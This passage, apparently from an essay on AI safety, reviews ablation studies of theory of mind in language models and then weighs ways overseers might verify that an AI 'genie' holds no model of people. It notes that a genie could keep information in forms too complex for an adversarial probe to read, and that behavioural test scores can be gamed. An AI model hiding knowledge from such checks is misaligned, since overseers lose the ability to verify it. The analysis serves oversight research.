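Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that most affect a model's performance on theory-of-mind tests by estimating how strongly each one affected errors. They excluded any of these that were also important for ordinary text, then replaced each of the rest with the average value of the other parameters in its part of the network.

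In Llama 3 8B, the changes affected at most about 240,000 of eight billion parameters, yet the average score fell from 61.69% to 49.00%. Changing the same number of parameters at random had almost no effect. For each model, the researchers tried changing many different numbers of parameters and reported the largest drop in score.

The separate scores make it doubtful that they had removed an ability to track beliefs. Two of the eight tests use Kosinski's stories about mislabeled containers. In one the character sees only the label, and in the other the container is open:

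| Model | False belief from a label | Open container | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% → 32.0% | 42.0% → 50.0% | 61.69% → 49.00% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5% → 96.0% | 41.0% → 17.0% | 60.81% → 51.69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18.5% → 54.5% | 58.0% → 45.5% | 38.25% → 38.13% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74.0% → 73.0% | 50.5% → 41.0% | 61.81% → 63.44% |

Two of the models got better at predicting false beliefs and worse at recognizing when a character could see the truth. They may simply have become more likely to repeat the label, whatever the character knew.

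The damage went beyond theory of mind. Most of the models became worse at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones. Most also scored lower on an exam covering 57 subjects, with particularly large losses in business ethics and smaller ones in subjects such as high school mathematics. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, a common method for representing the order of words. Jamba does not use this method, and none of the changes they tried reduced its average score.

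A model that loses track of word order will struggle to follow who left the room before the marble moved, but it will struggle with other text too. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggested in a Stevens Institute of Technology article about the published version of the study that models use their patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". If so, developers could not remove those patterns from a genie without making it worse at reading engineering reports.

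In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate theory of mind in the brain. They compared a model's activity on stories that call for reasoning about minds with its activity on control stories. One control story concerned an outdated bus schedule, which gives false information without anyone holding a false belief. They found the units (individual elements of the network's activity) that differed most between the two kinds of story, then set these to zero, up to 1% of all units. They did this in 20 models.

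The models got worse at theory of mind and at pragmatic reasoning, which includes working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. But setting the same number of apparently unrelated units to zero caused about three-quarters as much decline, so little of the decline was specific to theory of mind. The models that the researchers examined further also got worse at entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are and what happens to them, which a genie needs to keep track of trains.

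The evidence that these abilities rely on the same parts of the model is only suggestive. Three of the eight ways of selecting units produced most of the effect, and the researchers did not find a clear difference between the damage to pragmatic reasoning and to general language ability. Even so, neither experiment removed theory of mind while leaving engineering skills intact, which is what a behaviorist genie needs. Both experiments started with models that had already learned from human text, so filtering or routing during training might still work better.

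Changing a model's statements about minds is easier than removing its ability to model them, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) examines three models whose safety training had made them less likely to attribute minds to chatbots, objects and animals. When the researchers counteracted that training, the models attributed much more mind to all of these, but their scores on theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. A genie might therefore deny that anything has a mind and still predict its operators' beliefs very well.

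### Why counting information is not enough

Overseers who want a clear line between permitted and forbidden thought need a way to detect models of people. Garrabrant used mutual information to illustrate such a check, but relying on it would mislead them in several ways.

It doesn't account for how dangerous the information is. The rule about engineers and long appendixes might be a single bit, while a year of hourly passenger counts from 64 stations, at ten bits each, is about 5.6 million bits.

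Mutual information also can't distinguish a recording from a model. For any calculation f,

I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y),

which means that processing data never adds information about X. Raw footage from station cameras therefore contains at least as much information about commuters as any psychological profile computed from it. A genie that stored the footage and never analyzed it could score higher than one that kept only the profile.

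Hobson suggested in 2021 that a better measure would leave out whatever follows from physics and other background facts. If Z stands for those facts, the measure becomes

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

This would not count the knowledge that people fall when they step off a platform. It would still count the passenger numbers.

A deeper problem is that mutual information applies to things that could have turned out differently, and overseers can't train a genie in many worlds with different kinds of people to see whether its internal states change. The discussion of Christiano's proposal considered replacing the calculation with a game. One program, the adversary, tries to extract facts about people from the genie's internal states, and developers train the genie so that the adversary fails. But an adversary that already knows about people can answer the questions without looking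 at the genie. If developers limit the adversary's time or computing power to stop it from learning the answers itself, the genie might keep the information in a form too complicated for the adversary to read.

Overseers could still apply the measure to facts that they control. Suppose they choose between two auditors by tossing a coin and don't tell the genie the result. If a probe can read the choice from the genie's internal states 80% of the time, the states contain at least

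1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

about who the auditor is. This would reveal that information about the auditor was leaking to the genie, but not whether the genie understood auditors in general.

### What a check would have to find

Developers could check directly by looking for variables that represent what someone believes or wants, then altering them to see whether the genie's behavior changes. They have found such variables in language models using probes trained on stories that state what each character knows. The training data for a genie that learns about alloys and timetables would contain no such stories. Its variable for "expects a strike" might be hard to distinguish from the other quantities in an electricity forecast.

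Testing the genie's answers would not be enough to show that it has no model of people. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* explains that most studies of theory of mind in language models examine behavior, which does not reveal how a model represents mental states. Test scores can also reflect guessing rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their four-choice biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. They had to remove questions that models could answer without reading them.

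The check would also have to continue while the genie works, because the genie could build a model of an engineer from documents it receives during a job. A scan of the finished network before release would miss that model.

To test for knowledge of people stored in the network, overseers could briefly train a copy on questions about people and compare how quickly it improves with how quickly a new network of the same size does. If the copy improved much faster, it might have had hidden knowledge of people, though it might also be better at learning in general. If it improved no faster, the overseers would have some evidence that the knowledge was absent. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks the machinery for a harmful behavior. But they caution that 10,000 steps is not much training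 in absolute terms, and that a better attack might recover more than theirs did.
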